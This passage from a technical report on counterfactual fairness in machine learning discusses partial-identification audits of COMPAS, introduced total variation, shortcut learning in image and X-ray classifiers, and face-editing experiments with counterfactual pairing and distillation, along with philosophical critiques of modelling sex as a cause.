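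A second difficulty concerns the claim that the criteria are equivalent. The proof shows that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies the matching group criterion. To prove the converse, Anthis and Veitch need an assumption called faithfulness, which excludes effects that happen to cancel exactly. Silva's counterexample from the first section, the score that compares people with their own group's average, satisfies parity through such a cancellation.

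Exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by accident, but a developer can produce it on purpose. Anthis and Veitch suggest enforcing counterfactual fairness with existing tools for group fairness, and such a tool may reach parity by making effects cancel. The resulting model would meet the group criterion without being counterfactually fair. Silva names their paper as one to read critically for hidden assumptions, but he does not specify them.

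### Auditing a model when the graph is uncertain

All these results assume a known causal graph, which an auditor rarely has. An auditor who sees only religion and app use can't tell whether religion causes people to install the app, which would make the lender's rule counterfactually unfair, or whether the two share a common cause, which would make it counterfactually fair. Both explanations fit the 24-point difference in app use equally well. If the auditor allows for both, giving members of group 0 the other religion could change their approval rate by anything from −38 to +62 points, because the auditor knows that 38% of them have the app but not how many would have it with the other religion.

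Partial identification reports a range for the counterfactual effect instead of a single number. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, first run an algorithm that finds the causal graphs compatible with the data, including graphs with hidden common causes. They discard the graphs that conflict with background knowledge, such as those in which a criminal record affects a person's age. For each remaining graph, they repeatedly draw values for the hidden variables and structural equations that could have produced the data, and calculate the counterfactual effect each time. They report the interval that contains the middle 95% of the results.

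The method does not assume that effects are linear, but it does require the recorded variables to have finitely many values. Rho and colleagues prove that hidden variables with a limited number of values can then represent every possibility. With four yes-or-no variables that all share hidden causes, 17 values per hidden variable are enough. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true effects.

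Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a score above 5 out of 10. In the graph the researchers settled on, no sequence of arrows leads from race to the score, so the counterfactual effect of race is zero and COMPAS meets the 2017 standard with respect to race. The spurious effect, the part of the gap that comes from common causes, is between 23 and 28 percentage points and accounts for the entire gap.

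If the graph is right, this is a real system with the same pattern as the loan example. But the zero is derived from the graph, not from measuring what would happen to a defendant of another race. Rho and colleagues used a single graph for each protected attribute and warn that another search algorithm might have produced a different one. When they introduce their method, they draw an arrow from race to criminal record because a biased judge may be stricter. If the COMPAS graph included that arrow and criminal record affected the score, race could affect the score through the record, and COMPAS might no longer be found counterfactually fair. I would treat the result as an illustration of how the gap can arise, not as a finding that COMPAS is fair.

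The intervals for sex are much wider, but some of them exclude zero. For a woman with at most two prior charges who faces a misdemeanour charge, being male would raise the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. For a woman with more than two prior charges who faces a felony charge, being male would lower it by 2 to 41 percentage points. An auditor could conclude that the score is counterfactually unfair with respect to sex under the assumed graph, but could not say by how much.

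Allowing more graphs makes an audit better reflect uncertainty about the causal structure, but usually makes its results less precise. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) resample the data many times, search for graphs in each sample, and calculate for every graph how many decisions would change if A changed. In a simulation with 1,000 records, they obtained 327 graphs without background knowledge and 109 after specifying that A comes before the two inputs.

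Forbidding an arrow from A to either input lowered the average share of decisions that changed, and for one input the interval also stayed fairly narrow. A narrow interval means that the permitted graphs give similar results, so an auditor who forbids an arrow that belongs in the graph may get a precise but wrong answer.

Valério and colleagues use a search algorithm that assumes no hidden common causes and no selection bias, which is a serious limitation for the problem in this report. Given the lender's data on religion and app use, the algorithm could only draw an arrow from one to the other. Both possible graphs would be wrong, and the rule would count as unfair under one and fair under the other.

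Better data can help the auditor more than a better algorithm. If the auditor also recorded region, they could compare the two religions within each region and would find equal rates of app use. A common cause easily explains these equal rates, but an arrow from religion to app use could explain them only if another influence happened to cancel its effect exactly.

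## Why training gives weight to a variable that does not cause the outcome

The lender in the loan example relied on app use because this made its predictions of repayment more accurate. Training searches for the prediction rule with the lowest average loss, which measures how far predictions are from outcomes. An input that helps predict the outcome Y lowers the loss whether or not it causes Y.

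A common loss is squared error, (Y − Ŷ)². A lender that has no information to tell applicants apart minimises the average loss by giving them all a score of 0.70, for an average of 0.2100. With app use as an input, the best scores are 0.78 and 0.62, and the average loss falls to 0.2036. In general, the best predictor based on a single input W lowers the average loss by the variance of E(Y | W), the average outcome at each value of W. This reduction is positive whenever that average differs between values of W.

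An improvement as small as 0.0064 can decide whether lending is profitable. Suppose a repaid loan earns 3 and a default costs 7, so the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 0.70. Approving everyone earns nothing on average. Approving only app users earns 0.78 × 3 − 0.22 × 7 = 0.80 per loan, or 0.40 per applicant.

If the lender could see who is careful with money, the error would fall to 0.17 and app use would not improve the prediction, since careful applicants repay at 90% whether or not they use the app. Approving only careful applicants would earn 1.00 per applicant, and the gap between groups would be zero.

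An inaccurate measure of carefulness would not stop a model from using the app. Suppose the lender's record of carefulness is right for 80% of applicants, whether or not they have the app. Among those recorded as careful, 86% of app users would repay, compared with 75% of the others, so the app would still help predict repayment. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) reports a similar result for linear models in which causal and non-causal inputs share a common cause. A correctly specified model gives the non-causal inputs zero weight on average, unless the causal inputs are measured with error.

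Real datasets rarely contain error-free measurements of every cause of the outcome. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they used existing research to identify the inputs that almost certainly affect the outcome. For diabetes, these were sex, education, former smoking and marital status. High blood pressure and heart disease did not qualify, because diabetes makes them more likely.

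In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were more accurate than models that used only causes of the outcome, both in the population that supplied the training data and in a new one, such as another racial group in the diabetes task. Adding effects of the outcome as inputs alongside its causes also improved accuracy in the new population.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that many non-causal inputs in these datasets had a stable relationship with the outcome. When they simulated data in which that relationship reversed between training and testing, the model restricted to the causal input did better. A developer who cares only about accuracy therefore has little reason to drop a non-causal covariate, unless they expect its relationship with the outcome to change.

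### Introduced total variation

A covariate that improves accuracy can also make the predictions more unequal than the outcomes. To measure this, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, define introduced total variation (ITV) as the size of the group gap minus the size of the outcome gap:

ITV = |E(Ŷ | A = 1) − E(Ŷ | A = 0)| − |E(Y | A = 1) − E(Y | A = 0)|

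If ITV is positive, the gap in predictions is larger than the gap in outcomes. In the loan example, borrowers of the two religions repay at the same rate, so ITV equals the gap in predictions, which is 0.038 for the lender's scores and 0.24 for its decisions. For the bank in the previous section, whose customers were a selected group, ITV is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21.

A perfectly accurate predictor has an ITV of zero, because its predictions equal the outcomes. A positive ITV therefore means that the model makes errors and that their average differs between the groups. Equalised odds rules this out when Y is yes or no and predictions lie between 0 and 1. In that case,

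group gap = outcome gap × [E(Ŷ | Y = 1) − E(Ŷ | Y = 0)]

The absolute value of the bracket is at most 1, so the group gap cannot exceed the outcome gap. But a model with an ITV of zero can still violate equalised odds.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses a similar measure, the disparity in predictions minus the disparity in the data, to study automated scoring of English learners' answers. A scoring model may learn to treat phrasing typical of high-scoring fluent students as a sign of subject knowledge, and then mark down English learners who know the material.

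### Two criteria for a widened gap

Ashurst and colleagues begin with a model that uses only a job applicant's degree to predict whether they will pass a hiring test. Among men, 80% have a degree in maths and 20% in statistics, and among women the proportions are reversed. The pass rate is 51% for mathematicians and 49% for statisticians, so the outcome gap between men and women is 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012.

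Under squared error, the best predictions are the pass rates, 0.51 and 0.49, so the group gap is also 0.012 and ITV is zero. Zero-one loss counts only whether a yes-or-no prediction is right or wrong, so the best prediction is the more likely result. The model therefore predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which raises the group gap to 0.6 and ITV to 0.588.

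If there are equal numbers of men and women, using this rule instead of predicting that everyone will pass raises accuracy from 50% to 51% and creates a gap of 60 points.

Their first theorem covers any loss function. Write W ⊥ A when no open path connects W and A in the causal graph. The graph allows a model in which every optimal predictor has a positive ITV if and only if some input W meets two conditions:

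- not (W ⊥ A)
- not (W ⊥ Y | the other inputs)

In words, an input that is useful for predicting Y, even when the other inputs are known, is statistically connected to the protected attribute.

If none of the inputs connected to A is useful, an optimal predictor can ignore them all. Its average prediction is then the same in both groups, so the gap in predictions is zero and cannot exceed the outcome gap. Conversely, Ashurst and colleagues show how to choose probabilities that produce a positive ITV in any graph that meets the conditions, though other probabilities may not produce one. A developer can therefore use the graph to rule out a widened gap in advance, but needs data to show that one will occur.

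Many models output probabilities and train on losses that reward predicting the expected outcome, E(Y | inputs). Squared error is one such loss, and cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened, is another. With these losses the criterion is stricter. ITV can be positive for every optimal predictor only if, in addition,

- A is not an input
- not (A ⊥ Y | inputs)

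so knowing A would help to predict the outcome. To see why, suppose that A is an input, or that it adds nothing once the inputs are known. The average prediction in group a is then

E(Ŷ | a) = E[E(Y | inputs) | a] = E[E(Y | inputs, a) | a] = E(Y | a)

The middle step uses the supposition. Each group's average prediction equals its average outcome, so ITV is zero. This explains the hiring test under squared error, where gender does not improve the predictions once the model has the degree.

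The stricter conditions hold in their second example. A model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course from the result of an initial test. Half the women and half the men have high musical aptitude. In both sexes, 95% of people with high aptitude and 5% of the others pass the final test, so the outcome gap is zero. The initial test is biased, because all men with high aptitude pass it but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. Among people with low aptitude, 5% of each sex pass it.

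The model does not receive gender as an input, so it has to give women and men with the same initial result the same score:

| Initial test | Women who pass the final test | Men who pass the final test | Model's score for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 90.3% | 90.7% | 0.905 |
| Failed | 13.6% | 5.0% | 0.095 |

Failing the initial test is weaker evidence of low aptitude for a woman than for a man, but a model that doesn't use gender cannot account for this. Its score of 0.095 for people who fail is too low for women and too high for men. Since 47.5% of women and 52.5% of men pass the initial test, the group gap in scores is 0.05 × (0.905 − 0.095), or about 0.04. Under zero-one loss, the gap is 0.05. The model introduces all of this gap, although the outcomes it learned from were unbiased.

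ITV can also be negative when a model has learned something objectionable. In the third example, a model learns to imitate human reviewers who score applicants' CVs. The reviewers give 5 points for either a maths or a statistics degree, then add a point for men and subtract one for women. The model's only input is the degree. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians, so the score that minimises squared error is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 for a mathematician and 4.4 for a statistician.

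The gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, so ITV is −1.28. But the model now scores one degree higher than the other, which the reviewers did not. A man with a statistics degree drops from 6 points to 4.4 because most people with his degree are women. Ashurst and colleagues therefore also compare the effect of gender through a particular input. The effect through the degree is zero in the reviewers' scores and 0.72 in the model's. They point out that statisticians would lose points in the same way if men scored higher because of coding experience that the job requires.

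In all three examples the protected attribute affects the input, since gender influences degree choice and initial test results. The models are therefore counterfactually unfair. The examples show how learning can create or move a gap, but not how a counterfactually fair model can have one.

The criteria do not depend on the direction of the arrows between A and W. Any open path will do, including A ← R → W in the loan example. App use helps the lender predict repayment. Religion is not an input, but it would also help, since app users repay at 80.5% in one group and 76.5% in the other. The loan example therefore meets both criteria, and the lender's rule is still counterfactually fair.

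To find out how often the gap widens, Ashurst and colleagues generated random causal graphs with six variables, gave them random probabilities, and drew 1,000 models that met each criterion. Under zero-one loss, ITV exceeded the low threshold of 0.01 in 20% of the models that met the general criterion. Under a loss that rewards the expected outcome, it did so in 16% of those that met the stricter one. Changing the number of variables or arrows made little difference. A widened gap therefore does not require carefully chosen probabilities, but random ones are a poor guide to how common it is in lending or hiring.

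### Shortcuts in trained networks

The theorems describe optimal predictors, which don't need a covariate if the other inputs determine the outcome. Neural networks may rely on one anyway. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small network and an artificial task. Each example is a list of values that are either +1 or −1, and the correct label depends only on whether the first two values are equal. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label in nearly all examples.

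They analyse stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on a batch of examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples correctly, the loss changes the weights very little, so the network hardly learns the true rule.

If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the trained network gets almost every ordinary example right and almost every exception wrong. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut. When exceptions are more common, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule but also keeps the shortcut. The proof involves no protected attribute, but if exceptions were more common in one group, the network would make more of its errors on that group.

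The chest drain is a well-known shortcut in medical imaging. Doctors insert one to treat a collapsed lung, and it is visible on an X-ray, so it predicts the diagnosis without causing the disease. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a standard network on data in which three-quarters of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with a quarter of the other patients.

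The network scored a patient with both the disease and a drain above a patient with neither 99.5% of the time. When the sick patient had no drain and the other patient did, it scored the sick patient higher only 23% of the time. Kina and Petersen attribute this to calibration. Ordinary training matches scores to the disease rate among patients with drains and, separately, among patients without them. Where drains and disease are less closely linked, the scores are then too high for patients with drains and too low for patients without them.

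Such a shortcut can make a model perform differently for men and women if drains are more common in one sex. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, examined a large X-ray dataset in which 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. Their model gave higher scores to patients with drains, whether or not those patients had the disease. It was significantly more accurate for one sex, but the difference was no longer significant once they balanced the share of drains between men and women.

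Olesen and colleagues measured a gap in accuracy, not in average scores. But a model that gives higher scores to patients with drains will tend to overrate men without the disease more than women without it. The model would be counterfactually fair only if sex did not affect who gets a drain or anything else in the image that the model uses, which is implausible for chest X-rays.

Networks can also learn the protected attribute itself. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) removed information about age and sex from the lists of numbers that six models produce from eye photographs or chest X-rays, then retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of model and diagnosis tested. In a glaucoma dataset where the healthy patients were younger than the sick ones, the classifier's chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one fell by up to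 9 percentage points.

The loss might have occurred because glaucoma and ageing change the eye in similar ways, so removing information about age also removed signs of disease. Sharma therefore paired sick and healthy patients of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Age and sex then no longer predicted who was sick, and removing them no longer detectably reduced performance. The classifiers had apparently been using age and sex as evidence of disease. This fits the stricter criterion, under which A is not an input but would improve the prediction. It is not a case of counterfactual fairness, because age and sex affect the images.

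### How a cut-off enlarges the gap

In the loan example, a gap of 0.038 in average scores became a gap of 0.24 in decisions. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a more extreme case, in which a company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model that knows only the applicant's gender gives women a score of 0.49 and men 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.50, it hires all the men and none of the women, so a gap of 2 percentage points in scores becomes a gap of 100 percentage points in hiring rates.

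They call the difference between a person's decision and score the margin complement, M. With a cut-off t, a score S and a decision of 1 or 0,

M = 1 − S if S ≥ t, and M = −S if S < t

Since the decision equals S + M, the gap in decisions is the gap in average scores plus the gap in average M. In the loan example, M is 0.22 for app users and −0.62 for everyone else. Its average is −0.099 in group 1 and −0.301 in group 0, so the 24-point gap splits as follows:

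0.240 = 0.038 + 0.202

The cut-off accounts for about five-sixths of the gap, and would account for even more if app use predicted repayment less strongly. Suppose app users repaid at 71% and other people at 69%, a difference of two points instead of 16. The gap in average scores would be less than half a point, but with a cut-off of 0.70 the lender would still approve exactly the same people.

A cut-off can also shrink a gap, which Plecko and Bareinboim call bias amelioration. With a cut-off of 0.60, the lender would approve everyone, so the 3.8-point gap in scores would produce no gap in approvals.

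They also prove that the gap in scores equals the outcome gap under assumptions that include no unmeasured confounding and a score that uses the protected attribute. The cut-off then accounts for any difference between the outcome gap and the gap in decisions. The lender's score omits religion, which is why a gap of 0.038 appears before anyone applies a cut-off. If religion were an input, the average scores would be equal but the lender would still approve the same people, so the cut-off would account for all 24 points.

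Ashurst and colleagues note that a lottery that approves each person with a probability equal to their score keeps the gap in decisions as small as the gap in scores. The lender would then approve 71.9% of group 1 and 68.1% of group 0, but it would also refuse some people with the app and approve many without it. With the earlier figures of a gain of 3 for a repaid loan and a loss of 7 for a default, its profit per applicant would fall from 0.40 to 0.064.

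Plecko and Bareinboim examined cut-offs in two datasets. One came from a Boston hospital, where the task was to select the half of intensive-care patients at highest risk, and the other covered defendants scored by COMPAS. In both, the cut-off contributed to every causal component of the racial gap that they measured.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, also used the COMPAS data. They trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether a defendant had a high risk score. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high risk score in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They attribute the increase to biased arrest records, which make traits that are more common among Black defendants look like signs of risk.

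Biased records can explain a gap in the data, but they do not by themselves explain why the gap is larger in the predictions. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions could enlarge the gap even if the records were unbiased. The larger ratio also does not establish a positive ITV, because a ratio can rise while the difference in percentage points falls. If the high-risk rates went from 40% and 20% to 24% and 9%, the ratio would rise from 2 to about 2.7, but the difference would fall from 20 points to 15.

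## Experiments on face image classifiers

The medical networks in the previous section were not counterfactually fair. In work presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Jung and colleagues trained networks to come close to counterfactual fairness and then measured how differently the networks treated men and women. The networks classified photographs of faces, and the suspected non-causal covariate W was hair length.

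### Editing photographs to change apparent sex

Measuring counterfactual fairness directly requires two pictures of the same person that differ only in sex and whatever sex affects. Nobody can photograph the counterfactual version of a person, so Jung and colleagues made the second picture with an image editor.

The experiments started from two public collections of photographs. In CelebA, which shows celebrities, the classifier predicted whether a person has blond hair. In LFW, it predicted whether the person is smiling. The protected attribute A is the person's sex as it appears in the face.

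InstructPix2Pix edits a picture according to a written instruction, such as "turn the woman into a man". The researchers used it to produce 720 pairs of original and edited photographs from CelebA and 632 from LFW, balanced by sex and by label.

Five annotators judged each pair against guidelines that listed nine bodily features: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, lip fullness and hairline. A good edit changed such features correctly and left the rest of the face alone. Jung and colleagues kept the pairs that at least three annotators accepted, 230 from CelebA and 144 from LFW. In CelebA, the annotators rejected 80% of the edits that began with a man and 57% of those that began with a woman, so about two-thirds of the CelebA pairs they kept began with a woman.

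Five other annotators then checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, apparent sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in an average of 96.0% and 93.8% of pairs, respectively. This second check did not cover hair length, although the argument depends on the edits not changing it.

### Fewer flips, but no smaller gap

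The researchers measured three things:

- Flips with sex: the share of pairs in which the classifier gives the original and the edited photograph different predictions. Counterfactual fairness requires this to be zero.
- The equalised-odds gap: the difference between men and women with the same true label in how often they receive a given prediction. If the difference varies between labels, the larger one counts.
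- Flips with hair length: the share of photographs for which the prediction changes when an edit makes the hair longer or shorter.

The third measure used 160 CelebA photographs, 40 for each combination of sex and label, with strokes painted on by hand. The strokes marked where to add hair, in the hair's colour, or remove it, in the background colour. A second editor then turned each painted photograph into a realistic picture.

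They compared ordinary training with a method called counterfactual pairing. It takes an edited version x′ of each training photograph x and adds a penalty to the loss:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

Here f(x) is a list of numbers that the network computes for the photograph on the way to its decision. The penalty is zero when the network treats both versions alike. The CelebA results were as follows, with the gap in percentage points:

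| Training method | Accuracy | Flips with sex | Equalised-odds gap | Flips with hair length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 | 15.27% |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 | 20.37% |
| Distillation (explained below) | 93.08% | 4.44% | 13.23 | 10.85% |

Pairing removed three-quarters of the prediction flips caused by changing sex, but the equalised-odds gap rose by about four points. A classifier can have a large gap and still be highly accurate because few men in CelebA are blond. For example, if it recognised 85% of blond women and 35% of blond men, the gap would be 50 points, but its mistakes about blond men would barely affect its overall accuracy.

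The rise is weak evidence because it is smaller than the variation between seeds. Jung and colleagues ran each experiment with four random seeds, and under ordinary training the gap had a standard deviation of 5.57 points. On LFW, the share of predictions that flipped with sex fell from 18.06% to 9.20% while the gap rose from 7.66 to 8.74 points, again within the variation between seeds. The experiments do show that a classifier can become much more consistent without its gap shrinking.

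The edited photographs offer a better clue to the cause. The edits reverse a person's apparent sex but are supposed to keep the hair, so many of the "men" have the long hair of the women in the originals. On these photographs, the equalised-odds gap was 15.92 points after ordinary training and 62.82 after pairing. Jung and colleagues don't interpret these numbers, but they are what one would expect if the ordinary classifier used both face and hair, which now conflict, while the paired classifier relied mainly on hair. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just 230 photographs and no reported variation between seeds.

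Jung and colleagues suspect that sex and hair length are both shortcuts. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so anything that marks a woman helps to predict blond hair. If training stops the network from using one shortcut, it relies more on the other. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found on two other image benchmarks that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others.

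The hair-length measurements support this explanation only modestly. The increase from 15.27% to 20.37% is about eight of the 160 photographs. Cutting someone's hair also removes some of the evidence about its colour, so a prediction may change for a legitimate reason.

### A bound on the gap

Theorem 4.1 of the paper links the equalised-odds gap to a model's sensitivity to W. Assume that W is not a descendant of A but that an open path connects them. Assume also that different parts of a photograph show the label, the person's sex and W, and call the part that shows the label V. A counterfactually fair classifier ignores the part that shows sex, so its prediction depends only on V and W. Then, for each label y,

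|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σᵥ P(V = v | Y = y) · D(v)

where D(v) is the largest change in P(Ŷ = 1 | V = v, W) that a change in W can produce.

The proof compares men and women who have the same label. Only the label affects V, so V has the same distribution in both groups. Any difference in the groups' predictions must therefore come from differences in W, and it cannot exceed the largest effect that W has on the prediction, averaged over V.

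This is an upper limit, and the actual gap may be far below it. When W has two values, the proof gives a tighter limit by multiplying each D(v) by the difference between the groups in how often W takes one of those values among people with the same label. In the loan example, approval depends entirely on the payment app, so Theorem 4.1 allows a gap of 100 points. But among people who would repay, app use differs between the religions by only 24 points, and so does the approval rate. A classifier is certain to satisfy equalised odds if it ignores W, but if it relies on W, the gap may be large or small.

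The theorem also suggests that hair length does not explain the whole CelebA gap. Half of the 160 photographs show blond people. Even if all the predictions that changed with hair length were for blond people, hair length would have decided the prediction for only 41% of them, but the gap after pairing was 51 points. This comparison is rough, because the gap comes from the full test set and the paired classifier is not perfectly fair, but other attributes probably contribute. When Jung and colleagues tested which attributes a simple classifier could recover from the paired network's internal numbers, it recovered hair length with 65% accuracy, a fringe with 68% and a hat with 73%. All three are strongly associated with sex in CelebA.

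The paper assumes that there is no open path between sex and the label, which does not fit CelebA, where most blond people are women. The proof does not need this assumption because it only compares people who have the same label. Assuming that sex does not affect hair colour is enough. If sex did affect hair colour, a counterfactually fair classifier could not use hair colour at all.

Jung and colleagues built an artificial test from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, so that they could control the correlation between A and W. They split the categories into two classes and let A be grainy noise, which they added to 20% of the pictures in one class and 80% in the other. W was a change in contrast, and they varied how strongly it was associated with the noise using a setting that ran from 0.5 (no correlation) to 0.9. A computer can change the noise and leave the contrast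 exactly as it was, whereas no face editor can guarantee such an isolated change.

As the correlation grew, the paired classifier continued to ignore the noise, but its equalised-odds gap widened. Above a setting of 0.7, it was also more sensitive to contrast than the ordinary classifier. At 0.8, the results were:

| Training method | Flips with noise | Equalised-odds gap | Flips with contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
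| Ordinary | 17.90% | 27.46 | 21.38% |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.05% | 33.23 | 41.46% |

The gap after pairing had a standard deviation of 7.56 points, so this rise is uncertain too. But flips with contrast nearly doubled, which supports the shortcut explanation much more clearly than the hair-length edits do.

### Distilling a less sensitive classifier

If reliance on W causes the gap, reducing that reliance should shrink the gap. Jung and colleagues do this with knowledge distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Their teacher is a classifier trained in the ordinary way, because such classifiers relied less on hair length than those trained with pairing.

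For each pair of photographs, they average the teacher's internal numbers:

t = ½ [T(x) + T(x′)]

The student then pays a penalty for departing from this target on either photograph:

½ [‖f(x) − t‖² + ‖f(x′) − t‖²]

Both versions of a person have the same target, which discourages the student from using apparent sex. Averaging the teacher's outputs for the two versions may also help the student to recognise blond men, because the target for a blond man then includes the output for his edited female version, which the teacher is more likely to classify as blond.

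On CelebA, distillation with an added pairing penalty reduced the equalised-odds gap from 47.10 to 13.23 points and the share of predictions that flipped with sex from 10.26% to 4.44%. Accuracy fell by about two and a half points. Flips with hair length fell from 15.27% to 10.85%, a difference of about seven photographs, which again suggests that hair length explains only part of the gap. On LFW, the gap was already small and fell from 7.66 to 1.88 points, while flips with sex fell from 18.06% to 7.94%.

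The gap depends heavily on the choice of teacher. With a paired classifier as the teacher, the CelebA gap was 34.49 points instead of 13.23, and the LFW gap was 9.26 points, higher than under ordinary training. A developer who doesn't know which covariates matter cannot easily tell whether a teacher is suitable.

Distillation was not clearly the best method on CelebA. An existing group-fairness method, trained with edited photographs added to the data, had a gap of 14.36 points. Its predictions flipped with sex less often (3.87%) and were slightly more accurate than the distilled classifier's. On LFW, however, its predictions still flipped with sex in 19.36% of cases. On the edited CelebA photographs, the distilled classifier's gap was 21.86 points, far below the paired classifier's 62.82 but above the ordinary classifier's 15.92.

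The researchers did not filter the edits they used for training, although annotators had rejected more than two-thirds of the edited test photographs. To test the effect of faulty pairs, they deliberately corrupted some of the training pairs in the CIFAR-10 test. With 60% of pairs faulty, distillation produced a gap of 14.94 points, compared with 7.30 when all pairs were good and 27.46 under ordinary training. The method therefore tolerates bad edits to some extent, at least on simple images.

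### Later work with edited faces

No direct replication of the study appears to exist. The evidence on real faces covers one protected attribute, two labels with little practical importance, and fairly small networks. Results from a classifier that predicts blond hair may not hold for one that screens job applicants.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) address a different question in the closest later experiment, *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They edited 48 photographs of people at work to create 480 versions that differ in apparent race and gender. They kept clothing, pose and background the same and allowed small changes to hair only where a picture would otherwise look implausible. They showed pairs of versions to five models that process both images and text, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models favoured the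 male versions when asked who appeared to earn more, and the female versions when asked whom a user would feel more comfortable approaching.

These models are not counterfactually fair with respect to the face. But a model that ignored faces and judged people by their clothes would pass this test, even if men and women dressed differently. A face-only audit holds correlated attributes such as clothes constant, so it cannot detect the kind of gap that Jung and colleagues found.

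Editing a photograph can also change attributes that should stay the same. In *Decoupled Classifier-Free Guidance for Counterfactual Diffusion Models*, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied a common way of controlling how strongly an image generator follows its instructions, and found that applying a single strength to all attributes causes such spurious changes. InstructPix2Pix uses this kind of control too. If its edits changed hair length along with the face, some flips attributed to sex would really be due to hair length, and pairing would teach the network to ignore both.

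### Is hair length an effect of sex?

The study counts as evidence that counterfactual fairness permits a gap only if sex does not affect hair length. Jung and colleagues defend this assumption by defining sex as a set of visible bodily traits. A beard does not cause short hair, so hair length is not a descendant of A. They argue that photographs differ in this way from tabular data, where the sex variable usually stands for a genetic fact that no other variable causes. This is why, they say, the equivalence results of Anthis and Veitch and others do not carry over to images.

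But beards and short hair are associated because a person's sex affects both their facial features, through biology, and their hair, through social norms about how men and women should look. In a causal graph with these two arrows, changing only the facial features would not change hair length, but changing the person's sex from birth would often change both. Under the ancestry rule of Kusner and colleagues, protecting facial features would mean also protecting sex. Hair length would then be a descendant of a protected attribute, and a classifier that used it would be counterfactually unfair.

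On this broader definition, the paired classifier stopped using one effect of sex but continued to use another, so it kept its gap without becoming nearly fair. The label also becomes a problem, because if norms lead more women than men to dye their hair blond, a counterfactually fair classifier could not use hair colour to predict blond hair.

A causal graph treats sex and its effects as separate things that an analyst can change independently. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare this to Catholicism, where going to Sunday Mass is one of the practices that make the religion what it is, rather than a cause or effect of being Catholic. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics gave it up, the category itself would change.

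Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support this with an example about earlobes. Rejecting applicants because their earlobes are attached to the side of the head would be irrational and unkind, but it would lack the special wrong of sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If sex were only a bodily trait, sex discrimination would lack that special wrong too. It is especially wrong because of the social expectations and disadvantages tied to sex. They don't discuss hair length, but their argument extends to it. Where people regard long hair as feminine, a classifier that penalises long hair penalises part of what it means to be a woman there, regardless of how it treats jawlines.

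*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion, mainly about race. It argues that counterfactual fairness may only make sense if race is a biological attribute, a view that Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated. Kusner and colleagues suggested that researchers can at least experiment on how others perceive a person's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race to experiment on. They ask researchers to state what they take a category to be, why they chose that view and whom they consulted. They also ask how anyone knows which features do not depend on the category, which is the difficulty with hair length.

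Jung and colleagues meet several of these demands. They explain why they write "sex" and not "gender", list the features they mean, and say that fairness experts helped choose them. They also warn that a binary label cannot capture the full complexity of sexual traits and that nobody should use their data to categorise people by gender. The narrow definition also has a practical advantage, because an annotator can judge whether an edit has changed a jawline but not how a woman would have worn her hair if she had been a man.

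The researchers' treatment of makeup is harder to defend. Makeup is not a bodily trait, but the guidelines included it as a tenth feature because the editor tended to remove it when turning women into men, and the researchers did not want to reject pictures for that reason alone. As a result, the edited pairs often change one social convention, makeup, but are meant to preserve another, hair length.

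*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes another editing method that removes makeup but keeps hair length when it makes a CelebA face male. According to the paper, this happens because CelebA contains men with long hair, so hair length is less strongly associated with sex than makeup is. But the strength of these associations does not show whether sex causes either feature.

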